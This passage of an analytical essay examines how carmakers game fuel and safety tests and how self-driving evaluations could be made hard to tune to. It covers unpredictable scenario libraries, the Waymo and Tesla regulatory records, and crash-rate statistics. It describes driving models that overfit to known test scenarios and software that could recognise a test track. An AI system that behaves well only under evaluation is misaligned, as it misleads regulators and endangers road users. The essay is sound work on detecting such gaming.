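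The gap between test and road fuel consumption was small and fairly stable for models released before the limit. It then grew sharply, exceeding 50 per cent for 2014 models, so a car rated at 4 litres per 100 kilometres would have used more than 6. Reynaert and Sallee calculated that about 65 per cent of the improvement in the official ratings was false. The gap was similar for all carmakers.

Press reports suggested that makers had done it by fitting special tyres with low rolling resistance, removing mirrors and optional equipment, and taping over the seams in the bodywork, all of which the test procedure allowed. None of these methods needs software that recognises the test. The timing of the increase is less direct evidence of gaming than altered software would be, but the new rules gave every maker the same incentive at the same time.

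To explain why buyers did not punish this, Reynaert and Sallee modelled the full cost of a car, *f*, as

*f* = *p* + β*x*,

where *p* is the price, *x* is the car's true fuel consumption and β converts consumption into money over the car's life. The maker publishes a rating *m*, and gaming is the difference *g* = *x* − *m*. Buyers believe that consumption is

*x̃* = *x* − (1 − α)*g*,

where α is the share of the gaming they see through. If a car uses 6 litres, its rating is 4 and α is one half, buyers expect it to use 5.

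Without an emissions rule, gaming hurts buyers. They think the car is cheaper to run than it is, so the maker can charge more, and some people buy a car they would otherwise have rejected. Drivers eventually notice how much fuel they use. In an earlier draft, *Self Regulation, Corrective Policy and Goodhart's Law*, Reynaert and Sallee (2016) described how buyers could then turn away from makers that had gamed the test, which would help deter other makers from doing the same.

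Under an emissions rule, honest compliance makes the car more expensive to build, and part of that cost reaches the buyer. Gaming avoids the cost and keeps the car cheaper. Buyers may still be misled about fuel use, but the lower price can more than make up for it. Because the harm from the extra carbon is spread across everyone, each buyer can be better off with the gamed car even though buyers as a group would prefer honest ratings.

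In simulations based on the European car market, gaming that made fuel costs look 5 per cent lower left buyers €25 per car worse off when no rule applied. Under a rule requiring a 5 per cent improvement, buyers were €200 per car better off if all makers gamed the test than if all complied honestly. The rule also roughly tripled the profit a single maker could gain by gaming while the others stayed honest. These amounts depend on the model's assumptions, including that gaming costs a maker a fixed sum however many cars it sells. The gap between test and road is measured directly from fuel records and does not depend on the model.

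### What carries over from fuel to safety

The model applies best to dangers that fall on people outside the car. If a safety rule requires an expensive sensor that mainly protects pedestrians, a maker that gamed the test could leave it out and charge passengers less, while pedestrians took the risk. Similarly, in Templeton's example, a car breaks traffic laws to save its rider time, and customers might reward the maker for this.

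Passengers have a reason to avoid a car that endangers them, but they would find it hard to recognise one. A driver notices a 50 per cent gap in fuel use after a few visits to the filling station. If the risk of a serious crash rose from one in a million trips to two in a million, almost no rider would notice from experience. Customers would have to rely on published crash figures or news reports, so market discipline would probably work more slowly for safety than for fuel economy.

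The same research also offers some support for liability. Reynaert and Sallee preferred a fuel tax to a rule based on ratings because drivers pay the tax on the fuel they actually burn, which would give buyers a reason to want cars that are economical on the road. Liability similarly charges a company for the crashes its cars actually cause, and the company cannot avoid that charge by gaming a test.

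Unlike a fuel tax, which is collected on every litre, liability depends on a crash, a claim and a court. A company may also expect to sell the business before a rare danger causes a crash. Liability therefore protects best against frequent, visible faults in the cars of a company that can afford to pay, and least against rare faults or those of a company close to bankruptcy.

### US practice in December 2026

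NHTSA writes the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which cover equipment such as brakes, lights and mirrors. After a maker certifies a vehicle, NHTSA can inspect it, demand records, investigate defects and require a recall. Since 2021 it has also ordered companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles. But no federal standard yet covers how well an automated system drives, so the maker's certification does not cover it either.

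Tesla's Cybercab is a test of how well this system works when the maker and the regulator disagree. On 3 September 2026, after telling NHTSA that the two-seat robotaxis met every applicable standard, Tesla began offering rides in them in Austin. They have no permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. NHTSA opened an audit the same day, covering an estimated 1,000 vehicles. It wanted to examine the data behind Tesla's certification and how far the company had relied on its own judgment that some standards did not apply (NHTSA, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026).

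Later that month NHTSA ordered Tesla to answer under oath, with up to $139 million in penalties at stake (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell*). Primary Ignition's *Tesla Cybercab NHTSA Probe Escalates to Sworn Affidavit Demand* (2026) describes 21 requests. One is about a standard that requires a foot control for the brakes, which the Cybercab lacks. Another concerns whether Tesla certified the car with temporary controls attached and removed them before putting it into service. If it did, the certified car would have differed from the one passengers ride in, as Daihatsu's test cars differed from those it sold.

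Tesla replied by the deadline of 30 October and asked NHTSA to keep the whole response confidential. UA.News' *Tesla seeks confidentiality for NHTSA Cybercab safety response* reports that the only substantive document still public was a 30-page guide for emergency crews. By then NHTSA had not found that the Cybercab broke any standard, and its chief counsel had not yet ruled on the request. The regulator can therefore obtain a maker's evidence, but outside experts may be unable to check it.

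Amazon's robotaxi company, Zoox, applied for an exemption in August 2025 and began commercial service under it in July 2026, according to Protos' *Tesla drops 6% as Cybercab faces federal audit* (2026). Such exemptions limit a maker to deploying 2,500 vehicles a year. Tesla avoids the cap by self-certifying, at least until NHTSA or a court rejects its certificate.

Farrah counted 26 states with laws on the deployment of automated vehicles. Most of these laws deal with traffic rules, insurance and cooperation with the police, because only the federal government can set national standards for vehicle design and performance.

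California goes further than most states. It has required permits for testing automated cars on public roads since 2014 and for deploying them since 2018, and a separate state commission licenses companies to carry paying passengers. Under the 2018 rules, a company that wanted to deploy its cars had to show that it could pay $5 million in damages and certify that it had tested the cars and was satisfied they were safe. The state decided whether to allow cars to be deployed before they were, but it relied largely on the company's own evidence. It can also suspend a permit, as it did with Cruise, which gives it some of the power over robotaxi companies that its air regulator had over Volkswagen.

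Congress has considered two main bills, and neither has become law. The SELF DRIVE Act would require federal safety standards for automated vehicles by September 2027. Fox News' *Congress moves to set national rules for self-driving cars, overriding states* reports that House members advanced it in committee by 12 votes to 11. The bill would stop states from prohibiting the manufacture or sale of automated driving systems "in whole or in part", according to FreightWaves' *Self-driving bill greenlights revenue-generating rigs* (2026). Courts would have to decide whether that wording allowed permits like California's.

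The bill would also create a national crash database. Companies would have 30 days to report a crash that killed someone, sent someone to hospital, set off an airbag, struck a vulnerable road user or left a vehicle needing a tow. States could not demand the same data from the companies, so they would have to rely on the federal database.

The BUILD America 250 Act, a highway funding bill, would give the transport department two years to write a standard for driverless trucks. Under it, manufacturers would certify, through a safety case, that their trucks are at least as safe as those with human drivers. According to FreightWaves' *BUILD America 250 Act hands AV trucks a fed framework*, the manufacturer would take on a driver's duties, but the bill leaves existing liability rules unchanged. Courts would still decide who pays after a crash. The bill therefore comes close to Templeton's recommendation,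 although it doesn't require manufacturers to insure themselves.

A House committee approved the truck bill by 62 votes to 2 in May, but the full House never voted on it, according to Land Line's *Dec. 11 highway bill deadline looms* (2026). Both bills will lapse when a new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, unless they pass first. Rick Larsen, the Democrat expected to chair the House transport committee, has said he will not start from scratch. Streetsblog USA's *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill* (2026) reports that campaigners want him to drop the bill, partly because they think it would speed the arrival of untested vehicles.

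NHTSA is meanwhile removing requirements written for human drivers. In June it proposed dropping the brake-pedal rule for vehicles that people will never drive, and in October it proposed changes to the lighting standard. It also plans the first federal tests of how automated vehicles drive. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, told Bloomberg that officials aimed to finalise them before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. NHTSA had scheduled a first request for public comment for October 2026, but Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026), published on 19 November, does not list the request among the agency's recent actions.

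NHTSA wants these tests to be objective and repeatable so that, in Morrison's words, a manufacturer "can know with certainty" whether its vehicle passes. Self-certification needs such tests because a manufacturer cannot honestly certify a result it has no way to check. But manufacturers that can run the official test in advance can also tune their vehicles to it.

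## Whether a driving test can be kept from being learned in advance

NHTSA wants driving tests that a maker can run for itself before it certifies a car, but several engineers who design such tests want the exact conditions to be unpredictable to the maker. Their argument implies that an unpredictable test matters more than an independent tester. The Volkswagen case partly supports them, since the cars passed at California's independent laboratory, which followed the published driving cycle.

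### Random cases of equal difficulty

Mcity is a closed track at the University of Michigan for testing automated vehicles, with junctions, roundabouts and traffic lights. After the Uber crash in Tempe, Mcity's director proposed an independent track test that automated cars would take before driving on public roads. In *Mcity ABC Test*, Peng (2019) criticised the existing tests of driver-assistance systems for fixing the exact speeds and braking rates as well as the type of situation. Developers could tune a system to those values, and a pass would then reveal little about how it performed at others.

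Fixed test values do less harm in a crash test than in a test of driving software. Damage and injuries increase with speed, so a crash result at one speed is a good guide to the result at a slightly lower one. Driving software responds less regularly because its response depends on how the sensors, the recognition software and the load on the computer combine. A car might brake in time for a vehicle that cuts in 10 metres ahead but react too late to one that cuts in 12 metres ahead.

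Peng's remedy was to draw the numbers at random within set limits. This could be unfair, since one maker might draw thirty gentle cut-ins and a rival thirty violent ones. Peng therefore wanted every car to face the same number of cases at each level of difficulty, as two versions of an exam can contain different questions worth the same marks.

Peng (2020), in *Conducting the Mcity ABC Test*, explained how to sort the cases. The levels come from a study of 107 drivers, who stayed below 0.23 g in 99 per cent of their slowdowns, below 0.41 g in 99.9 per cent and below 0.65 g in 99.99 per cent (1 g is the acceleration of a falling object). Peng paired each braking level with a reaction time. If a pedestrian steps in front of a car, the distance the car needs to stop is

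*d* = *vt* + *v*² / (2*a*),

where *v* is its speed, *t* its reaction time and *a* its braking. At 40 km/h, Peng's levels work out as follows.

| Boundary | Reaction time | Braking | Distance needed to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between impossible and hard | 0.2 seconds | 0.65 g | 12 metres |
| Between hard and moderate | 0.4 seconds | 0.41 g | 20 metres |
| Between moderate and easy | 0.6 seconds | 0.23 g | 34 metres |

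A pedestrian who steps out 15 metres ahead of the car is a hard case, and one who steps out at 25 metres is a moderate case. Testers leave out impossible cases and trivial ones in which the car does not need to react. They then draw cases from statistical models of how people drive and walk. They do not reveal the exact numbers in advance, so a developer has to prepare for the whole range and not only for what Peng called the "test matrix".

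The test is named after its three parts. Accelerated evaluation covers car following, lane changes and left turns, with other drivers behaving more aggressively than usual. For behaviour competence, the tester picks the scenarios that suit the vehicle from a list of 50. Corner cases test the car's limits, for example whether a car that relies on cameras can recognise a black car on a dark night. Peng wanted the corner cases to be fixed, so a developer who learned of one could still tune a car to it.

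A car could also pass a safety test by driving so timidly that it blocked traffic. Peng proposed judging safety as pass or fail and separately rating how normally the car drove, perhaps with stars.

Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, found that a driving system can pass a hard case and still fail an easier version of it. The idea of equal difficulty relies on engineers' usual assumption that this won't happen. The study tested eight openly available driving systems at junctions, merges and lane changes. Four of them used AI to go directly from sensor data to driving decisions, and all four sometimes crashed in a case after passing a harder one. In the scenario types where this occurred, it affected 1.7 to 7.3 per cent of cases. Only one of the four more conventional systems did the same. Li and colleagues also cite work in which a system passed a test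 and then failed it when the testers rotated the whole scene on the map, with every speed and distance unchanged.

Two makers given sets of cases matched for difficulty may therefore still face tests that are not equally hard, and part of the difference in their scores will be luck. Using more cases at each level would reduce the effect of luck. The finding also counts against fixed tests, because if a system's behaviour is this irregular, a pass at one speed and distance is poor evidence that it would pass at similar ones.

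### Which tests are easiest to tune to

Izquierdo Gonzalo and colleagues came to similar conclusions as developers testing their own automated car. At UTAC, a test centre in France, they ran it through situations with dummy pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles. Some of these copied the tests of Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates new cars for safety. The car used neural networks to predict what other road users would do. When a dummy vehicle cut into its lane, the car detected the manoeuvre after 0.77 seconds on average, compared with about 1.08 seconds for a person and 1.56 seconds for an older prediction method. The car scored full points on the Euro NCAP tests, and UTAC reported that it was the only one of the cars compared that avoided every collision by itself in the hardest cut-in.

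Despite these results, the team criticised the tests. The dummies moved stiffly in straight lines, always looked the same and appeared one at a time against an empty background. The team warned that such strict repetition could lead to "tailored solutions that artificial intelligence systems can easily learn".

In one of their own trials, a dummy walked beside the road, stopped, turned its head towards the car and then crossed. The car recognised the face and came to a smooth stop 6 to 7 metres away. The dummy turned its head in every run, so the trial does not show how the car would respond to someone who crosses while looking at a phone.

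The team considered closed tracks more open to tuning than public roads, and a tester can also vary a simulation far more cheaply than a track. But the methods that are harder to tune a system for have other weaknesses. A drive on public roads will rarely include a child running out from behind a parked car, and nobody could safely stage one. A simulator can produce thousands of such events, but the children and the sensor readings are simulated.

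The team suggested making track tests harder to learn by slightly randomising the dummies' paths, varying the dummies' clothing and using several dummies at once. They also wanted cases in which a pedestrian approaches the kerb but does not cross, which would expose a car that had only learned to brake whenever it detected a dummy.

### The Michigan test of Autoware and a Tesla

Liu and colleagues, also at the University of Michigan, built a two-part third-party test and ran it on Autoware, an open-source driving system. The Driver Licensing Test has 14 scenarios that represent 71.5 per cent of crashes in the urban driving they studied. The Driving Intelligence Test puts the car in continuous traffic and estimates how often it crashes.

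For each licensing scenario, they calculated how hard the car would have to brake to avoid a collision and compared this with how hard people brake in recorded traffic. For the cut-in scenario, they used 11,701 real cut-ins. They sorted the cases into five risk levels and discarded the trivial and the unavoidable ones. They divided the rest into a grid, finer where the risk was high, and tested the centre of each cell. Unlike Peng's random draw, a grid is predictable, so a maker that knew the method and the data could work out the cases. But each scenario has dozens of cases spread over it, so tuning a car to all of them would come closer to learning the scenario properly.

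In simulation, Autoware avoided a collision in 499 of 723 cases but passed only 6 of the 14 scenarios, because one failed case failed the whole scenario. It avoided the pedestrian in all 50 cases at a crosswalk but hit the pedestrian in 26 of 33 cases away from one, so it would have had a perfect record with pedestrians if the test had included only crosswalks. Uber's software in Tempe had a similar weakness away from crosswalks.

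Crashes are so rare in ordinary traffic that a faithful simulation would consist mostly of uneventful miles. The Driving Intelligence Test therefore uses importance sampling, a statistical method that makes rare events more frequent and then corrects for the change. Suppose a reckless cut-in happens once in 10,000 encounters on real roads and the simulator produces it once in 10. Each crash that follows then counts as only

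*W* = *P* / *q* = (1/10,000) / (1/10) = 1/1,000

of a crash, where *P* is the real probability of the event and *q* its probability in the simulator. If the car crashes in a fifth of these cut-ins, the simulator records one crash in every 50 encounters. The corrected rate is 1/50 × 1/1,000, or one in 50,000. Without importance sampling, the tester would need about 50,000 encounters to see one such crash.

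In about 3,500 simulated laps of the Mcity roads, Autoware had an estimated 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the rate of an average human driver. To check the simulator, the team compared the crash rate of its simulated human drivers, 2.93 per million miles, with the rate of 3.00 from Michigan's crash records. This is a weak check because the team had used the same records to set how often the simulated drivers made mistakes.

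The behaviour of other traffic changed at random from lap to lap, which Liu and colleagues said reduces the risk of gaming. But the roads stayed the same, and developers can tune a system to roads as well as to traffic. *PlanT 2.0* (2025) reports that a driving model trained in CARLA, a widely used simulator, performed much worse when its training left out the test town.

The team also drove a real Lincoln running Autoware around the Mcity test track while a computer supplied virtual traffic. They saw several kinds of crash, consistent with the simulation, but did not report a crash rate. In one crash, a virtual car ran a red light and the Lincoln braked but still hit it. In both the simulation and the track test, the team gave Autoware the exact positions of other road users, so the results reflect its driving decisions but not how well it can detect road users with its sensors.

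The only commercial car in the study was a Tesla Model 3 running version 12.5.5 of Full Self-Driving. On the track, the team ran five cases each of two scenarios at about 20 miles per hour. In one, an oncoming car turned left across the Tesla's path, and in the other, a child dummy crossed away from a crosswalk. The Tesla passed all ten cases. A car that failed one such case in ten on average would still pass all ten about 35 per cent of the time, so the result is only weak evidence that the car is safe. Liu and colleagues presented the result as a demonstration that outsiders can run such tests. They attached a satellite-positioning unit to the car and needed no data from Tesla.

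### Changing the test to suit the car

A robotaxi can be harder to test from outside. In *Challenges for the Evaluation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023), Waymo engineers Schnelle, Kusano and colleagues put their own car through driver-assistance tests from Euro NCAP and NHTSA that they expected to be among the most difficult. The car avoided contact in every run, but in most of the tests it never got into the emergency the test designers had intended.

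In one Euro NCAP test, a child dummy runs out from behind two parked cars. Waymo's sensors detected the dummy before the parked cars hid it, so the car slowed early. It also slowed for the parked cars and for a junction further along the track. To create an emergency, the engineers parked two more vehicles in the way and put objects underneath to block the sensors' view. They also covered the track's signs and deleted part of the junction and its stop sign from the car's map. In another test, they cut the distance at which a vehicle moved in front of the car from 7.5 metres to 6 and then 3.

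Schnelle and colleagues warned that a maker's claim to have passed the unmodified tests could create false confidence, because its car might never have faced the hazard. This problem differs from tuning because the car had a real advantage over the systems the tests were written for, but the tests measured little besides that advantage.

The modifications also create a risk. The car relies on a detailed map, and Schnelle and colleagues acknowledged that someone could tamper with the results through the map made for the track. Even without tampering, results obtained with that map might not represent how the car drives elsewhere. The need for a map also limits how unpredictable a test can be, because a maker that has mapped the track knows where the test will take place, and its software can detect when the car is there. Random speeds and distances would not stop the software from recognizing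 the test.

Waymo has an interest in this argument, since Schnelle and colleagues concluded that track tests cannot be the basis for rating robotaxis and recommended a programme like the company's own, based on simulation and road driving. But the engineers described the changes in enough detail for other testers to judge them, and the difficulty they ran into is likely to recur with any car that detects objects from further away than the test designers expected. The equipment also restricts what a tester can randomise. The moving platform that carried the dummy vehicle could not brake repeatedly at more than about 0.5 g, and none of the car-to-car tests had a high probability of severe injury.

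### What a maker gains from knowing the scenarios

How much a leak matters depends on how much of the test leaks. Suppose a tester draws 50 scenarios at random from a large library and requires a car to pass all of them. The car passes every scenario that its developers have tuned it for and 90 per cent of the others. If the developers know a share *k* of the library, the chance of passing the whole test is

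(*k* + 0.9 × (1 − *k*))^50.

| Share of the library known | Chance of passing one scenario | Chance of passing all 50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 0.5% |
| Half | 95% | 8% |
| Four-fifths | 98% | 36% |
| All | 100% | 100% |

In every row, the car handles scenarios outside the library equally well, yet it almost always fails an unpredictable test and always passes a fully published one. The test would rarely reject a very good car, since one that could handle 99.9 per cent of all scenarios without tuning would pass about 95 per cent of the time.

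The middle of the table is harder to interpret. A car whose developers know four-fifths of the library has the same chance of passing as an untuned car that handles 98 per cent of all scenarios, so the tester cannot tell the two apart from the score.

The calculation also assumes that the maker gets one attempt. If the maker could draw the scenarios itself, as it might under self-certification, it could repeat the test until the system passed by luck. With a 0.5 per cent chance each time, this would take about 194 attempts on average, which is little work in simulation. A random test is therefore a safeguard only if someone else draws the scenarios and counts the attempts. This weakens the claim that unpredictability matters more than independence, since a test run by the maker is unlikely to stay unpredictable.

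### Comparing a published set with an unseen one

A tester can look for tuning directly by running one set of scenarios that the maker has seen and another that it has not. Suppose a car passes 98 of 100 published scenarios and 86 of 100 unseen ones. The standard error of the difference, a measure of how much it would vary by chance, is

√(0.98 × 0.02 / 100 + 0.86 × 0.14 / 100) ≈ 0.037.

The gap of 0.12 is about 3.2 standard errors. Chance alone seldom produces a gap of more than two.

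Such a gap would be good evidence of tuning only if the two sets were equally hard. Otherwise, an honest maker could look guilty because the unseen scenarios happened to be harder. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) addresses this with 100 pairs of short routes in the CARLA simulator. Both routes in a pair have the same location and traffic, but one uses a standard CARLA situation and the other changes a single thing, such as replacing a pedestrian with an animal.

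The researchers tested seven driving models that had learned from examples. On average, the models' success rate was 22.8 per cent lower on the altered routes than on the familiar ones. One model, SimLingo, dropped from 79.3 per cent to 55.0 per cent. The success rate of a program with hand-written rules fell by only 1.8 per cent, which indicates that the altered routes were passable. However, the program had an unfair advantage because the researchers had extended it to cover the new situations and it received exact information from the simulator.

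The models did worst when a wall stood across the road. In four out of five of these cases, the wall carried a full-size picture of a road. The four best models all scored zero, though they had scored close to 100 on the matching familiar routes. One of them, SimLingo, planned its path along the road in the picture.

Nobody designed these models to cheat, but they learned patterns particular to the simulator, which produced the same gap in performance between familiar and unfamiliar scenarios that deliberate tuning would. *LaWanle* (2026), a study of driving models that fail at simple turns, leaves out CARLA's interactive benchmarks because the simulator has few scripted scenes and a model can overfit to them. All of these are research models in simulation, so the gap may be a different size for robotaxis in service.

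Comparing the two sets would not reveal whether a car recognizes that it is being tested, because a car that detected the proving ground could drive equally carefully through both. Testers would still need to compare how the car drives on the track with how it drives on ordinary roads.

### Whether to keep the scenarios secret

Templeton, who made the case for self-certification, also doubted that anyone could keep a test library secret. In 2019 he criticised a plan by AVL, a European testing company, to draw tests at random from a very large library. An automated car records what its sensors detect, so each test would give the maker a copy of the scenario. Testers could require makers to switch off the recording, but he expected makers to have strong motives to break the rule, and thought those who did would not see it as cheating. A maker could also fix the faults that a failed test exposed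 and resubmit the car until it passed.

His other objection was that if a government laboratory finds a situation that cars handle badly and keeps it secret, a car may later crash in that situation on a real road. He thought a good library of test situations would benefit everyone more if it were open.

The Michigan study offers some support for this. One of the faults it exposed in Autoware left the car stuck in a roundabout after another vehicle edged into its path. Liu and colleagues reported the fault, and Autoware's developers fixed it. If the testers had kept it secret to protect their test, it might have remained.

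One reader replied that testers could show a maker only the scenarios it had failed and make it wait before retaking the test, with a long wait if the mistake could have killed someone. The reader also thought the penalties for cheating would deter makers, and doubted that a maker could develop a capable car from test scenarios alone.

The strength of the reply depends on the size of the library. Suppose it holds 1,000 scenarios and each attempt reveals 50 of them at random. After 10 attempts, the maker has seen about 40 per cent of the library, and the car in the earlier example has a 4.5 per cent chance of passing next time. After 31 attempts, the maker has seen about 80 per cent, and the chance is 36 per cent. If the maker had to wait three months between attempts, 31 attempts would take almost eight years. But ten makers who pooled their recordings could see as much of the library in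 three or four rounds. With a library of 100,000 scenarios, 31 attempts would reveal only about 1.5 per cent, and the chance of passing would hardly change.

Software can generate a library of that size, but many of its scenarios will be close variations of one another. A maker that has seen a cut-in at 7 metres has learned something about a cut-in at 8 metres. These figures may therefore understate how much of the library the maker learns, although some of what it learns will be real skill at handling cut-ins.

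Another option is to publish each scenario after testers first use it. This would address much of Templeton's concern about safety, because a dangerous situation would stay hidden only until then. But testers would constantly need new scenarios, and these would have to be as difficult as the old ones for results from different years to be comparable.

Peng proposed publishing the types of scenario and concealing only the exact numbers. Developers would then know that they must prepare for a child who runs out from behind a parked car, but not how fast or how far ahead. The European Commission publishes many of the numbers as well, in its rules for driverless vehicles.

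Myers and Saigol (2020), in *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems*, described a British system that would suit such a compromise. Its open-source database, MUSICC, stores scenarios with a range of values for each variable, and a computer draws test cases from those ranges. The rules for passing are short programs stored with the scenarios, so developers and the public can check them. The test cases can stay unpredictable even though the ranges and rules are public. Myers and Saigol cautioned that for the rarest and worst outcomes, even a perfect record in 10 million simulated cases might not demonstrate safety.

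Publishing a library of test scenarios does little harm if it covers everything that matters on the road, since a maker that learned all of it would have built a safe car. It is uncertain whether any library does. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026) reports interviews with practitioners at several companies that test automated driving. They keep adding scenarios from road data and from software that generates them, but some of the generated scenarios are unrealistic, and existing databases may miss much of the variety of real traffic. None reported an established method for deciding when a collection is comprehensive or realistic enough. Until such a method exists, testers who publish a library will also need scenarios from outside it to check whether a car can handle situations its maker did not prepare it for.

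## Whether crash records would expose a gamed test in time

Ordinary traffic produces situations that no maker can study in advance. The case for self-certification relies on this, because courts can hold a company liable only for crashes that happen and come to light. In-service monitoring, the collection of data on vehicles in use after approval or sale, also relies on it. Court cases or monitoring would expose a gamed safety test only if crashes build up quickly enough to form a pattern and someone records them accurately.

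### How far a fleet must drive to prove a low crash rate

Suppose a car has a collision once every *D* kilometres on average. If collisions happen independently of each other, the chance that it drives *m* kilometres without one is

e^(−*m*/*D*).

A car that collides as often as the average human driver has about a 5 per cent chance of driving three times the average human distance between collisions without having one (the exact multiple for 5 per cent is ln 20, or 2.996). If a car drives that far without a collision, we can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that it collides no more often than the average driver.

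*Are we nearly there yet?* (2020), a University of York blog post by a safety director at the car-parts maker Bosch, uses German crash statistics to estimate how far an automated car would have to drive to show that it is as safe as a human driver. People in Germany drive 3.85 million km between collisions on average, so the car would have to cover about 11.6 million km without one.

Deaths are much rarer. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the American rate at 1.1 to 1.4 fatal crashes per 100 million miles since 2014. Robotaxis drive mostly in cities, where the rate is different. In *Rise of the machines*, a 2026 study for the IIHS, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger counted 4,895 human drivers in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or one per 45 million miles, in the urban areas where Waymo operated, excluding freeways.

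The table below converts these distances into time by assuming that each car drives 1,000 miles a week. This is roughly a robotaxi's weekly mileage, since Waymo reported driving more than 4 million miles a week and Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* put Waymo's fleet at more than 4,000 cars.

| Human benchmark | Average distance between events | Distance needed without one | Time for 100 cars | Time for 4,000 cars |
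|---|---|---|---|---|
| German collisions | 3.85 million km | 11.5 million km | 1.4 years | 2 weeks |
| US fatal crashes, national rate | 71–91 million miles | 214–272 million miles | 41–52 years | 12–16 months |
| Drivers in fatal crashes in Waymo's areas | 45 million miles | 136 million miles | 26 years | 8 months |

These are the shortest possible times, because they assume no fatal crashes. If one occurs, the distance required rises from 3 to about 4.7 times the average distance between fatal crashes for human drivers. A company with 100 cars could not show from road data alone that its cars kill fewer people than human drivers do, because the cars would wear out first.

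### What Waymo's record can settle

Waymo has by far the longest published record. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Los Angeles, San Francisco, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. The company reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers, or 82 per cent fewer. It also reports 95 per cent fewer crashes that seriously injured or killed someone.

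Waymo's own staff did this analysis and an earlier peer-reviewed version, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), which covered 56.7 million miles. The human benchmark comes from police crash records and mileage estimates in the same counties, excluding freeways. Waymo weights it toward the parts of each city where its cars drive most and adjusts it for the 32 per cent of injury crashes that people do not report to the police. The benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, so beating it does not show that a car drives as well as a careful person.

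Teoh and colleagues independently compared about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 with human driving. Because companies had to report even trivial bumps, the three researchers read the reports and kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. That left 64 Waymo crashes, a rate 68 per cent below that of human drivers, and the rate of injury crashes was 81 per cent lower.

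The two studies agree on injuries overall but use very different human benchmarks. For San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues estimate 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo estimates 6.71. Waymo's figure is higher partly because it gives more weight to busy streets and allows for unreported crashes. Teoh and colleagues also used a wider urban area. A company could therefore make its record look much better by choosing its benchmark dishonestly.

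Waymo has now driven enough miles to settle the comparison with human drivers for common kinds of crash. At junctions, its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, where the benchmark predicts 404. They had 7 injury crashes with pedestrians against a predicted 93, and 9 with cyclists against 65. But they had 9 head-on crashes that set off an airbag against a predicted 13, and that difference could be due to chance. Waymo also says it has driven too few miles to compare deaths separately. At the urban rate above, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over the same distance. If Waymo's cars were half as deadly, the record would have only about a one in five chance of showing it.

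Robotaxis have fewer injuries partly because they often drive empty. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, compared the share of crashes that injure someone and estimated that occupancy accounts for about 42 per cent of the gap between automated and human-driven vehicles. Waymo replies that its airbags inflate whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes with an inflated airbag are also down by 82 per cent. This is good evidence against the suggestion that empty seats explain most of its advantage.

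Cars with a good overall record can also fail in specific situations. Stillman reports in *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior* that Waymo's cars repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses. The 2026 recall over construction zones addressed another such failure.

### Software updates

The York post points out that testers have to start counting miles again every time developers change the driving function. Miles that an old version drove are evidence about the new one only if someone shows that the two behave alike.

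If Waymo released new software every four weeks, each version would drive about 16 million miles. Over that distance, human drivers would have about 60 injury crashes and Waymo's cars, at their present rate, about 11. That difference would be enough to show that a single version injures people less often than human drivers do. But at the present rate, each version would average less than one injury crash with a pedestrian, so a new fault in detecting pedestrians could go unnoticed during those four weeks.

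Waymo pools the miles of all its versions because dividing them would weaken the statistics. Since its mileage has grown quickly, recent versions carry the most weight. Pooling is common in vehicle safety research, and it measures whether the service as a whole has reduced crashes. Waymo relies on its own tests and safety case to decide whether a new version is safe to release. The road record therefore cannot replace pre-release tests, which a dishonest company might game.

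### Disengagement counts depend on the route

Before a company has driven enough miles to compare crashes, people often judge it by its disengagements, the times when the system gave up control or the safety driver had to take over. California's rules for testing automated cars have required companies to report each year how often these happen, but a company can easily lower the number without improving the car.

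Suppose a system disengages once every 20,000 miles on freeways and once every 2,000 miles in a city centre. A company that drives 90,000 freeway miles and 10,000 city miles will report about 10 disengagements. A company that uses the same system but reverses the mix will report about 46, which makes the first company look almost five times better.

A company could also tell its safety drivers to intervene less readily, which would lower the count while making the tests more dangerous. And the reports cover only testing done under a permit, so they leave out driverless robotaxi services already in operation.

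### What US companies must report

The main source of US crash data is an order that NHTSA issued in 2021 and last amended in 2025. It applies to companies that NHTSA names, 106 of them in May 2026, and covers crashes in which the automation was on at some point in the 30 seconds before impact. According to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a company must report a crash within five days of learning about it if someone died or went to hospital, an airbag inflated, or a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For automated driving systems, it must also do so if a vehicle needed towing. Less serious crashes of automated vehicles go into a monthly report, which leaves out many minor bumps in which another vehicle hit the automated one.

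The order does not require companies to report how far their vehicles drive. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily, but according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), other companies do not. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate those companies' crash rates, and a company with a high crash rate has little reason to publish its mileage.

According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, companies may also ask the agency to keep three items confidential: the version of the automation, whether the vehicle was within the conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash. An outsider looking for a gamed test would need the version to see whether an update made things worse, the conditions to see whether the company had tested only in easy ones, and the account to see what the car did. Teoh and colleagues found that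 companies had blacked out part of nearly every account, and some accounts entirely.

In 2026 several organisations asked NHTSA to collect more data, but it declined to require mileage, near misses or independent verification of the reports. It described its crash-reporting order as an "early-warning mechanism" for finding defects and said that verification would delay reports and add to their cost. It can demand more data when it investigates, and it checks the reports against police records, news stories and complaints. These are reasonable grounds for a quick first report, but verification could come afterwards without delaying it. NHTSA also plans to make the order a permanent regulation, which would reopen these questions.

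### Reports that are incomplete or late

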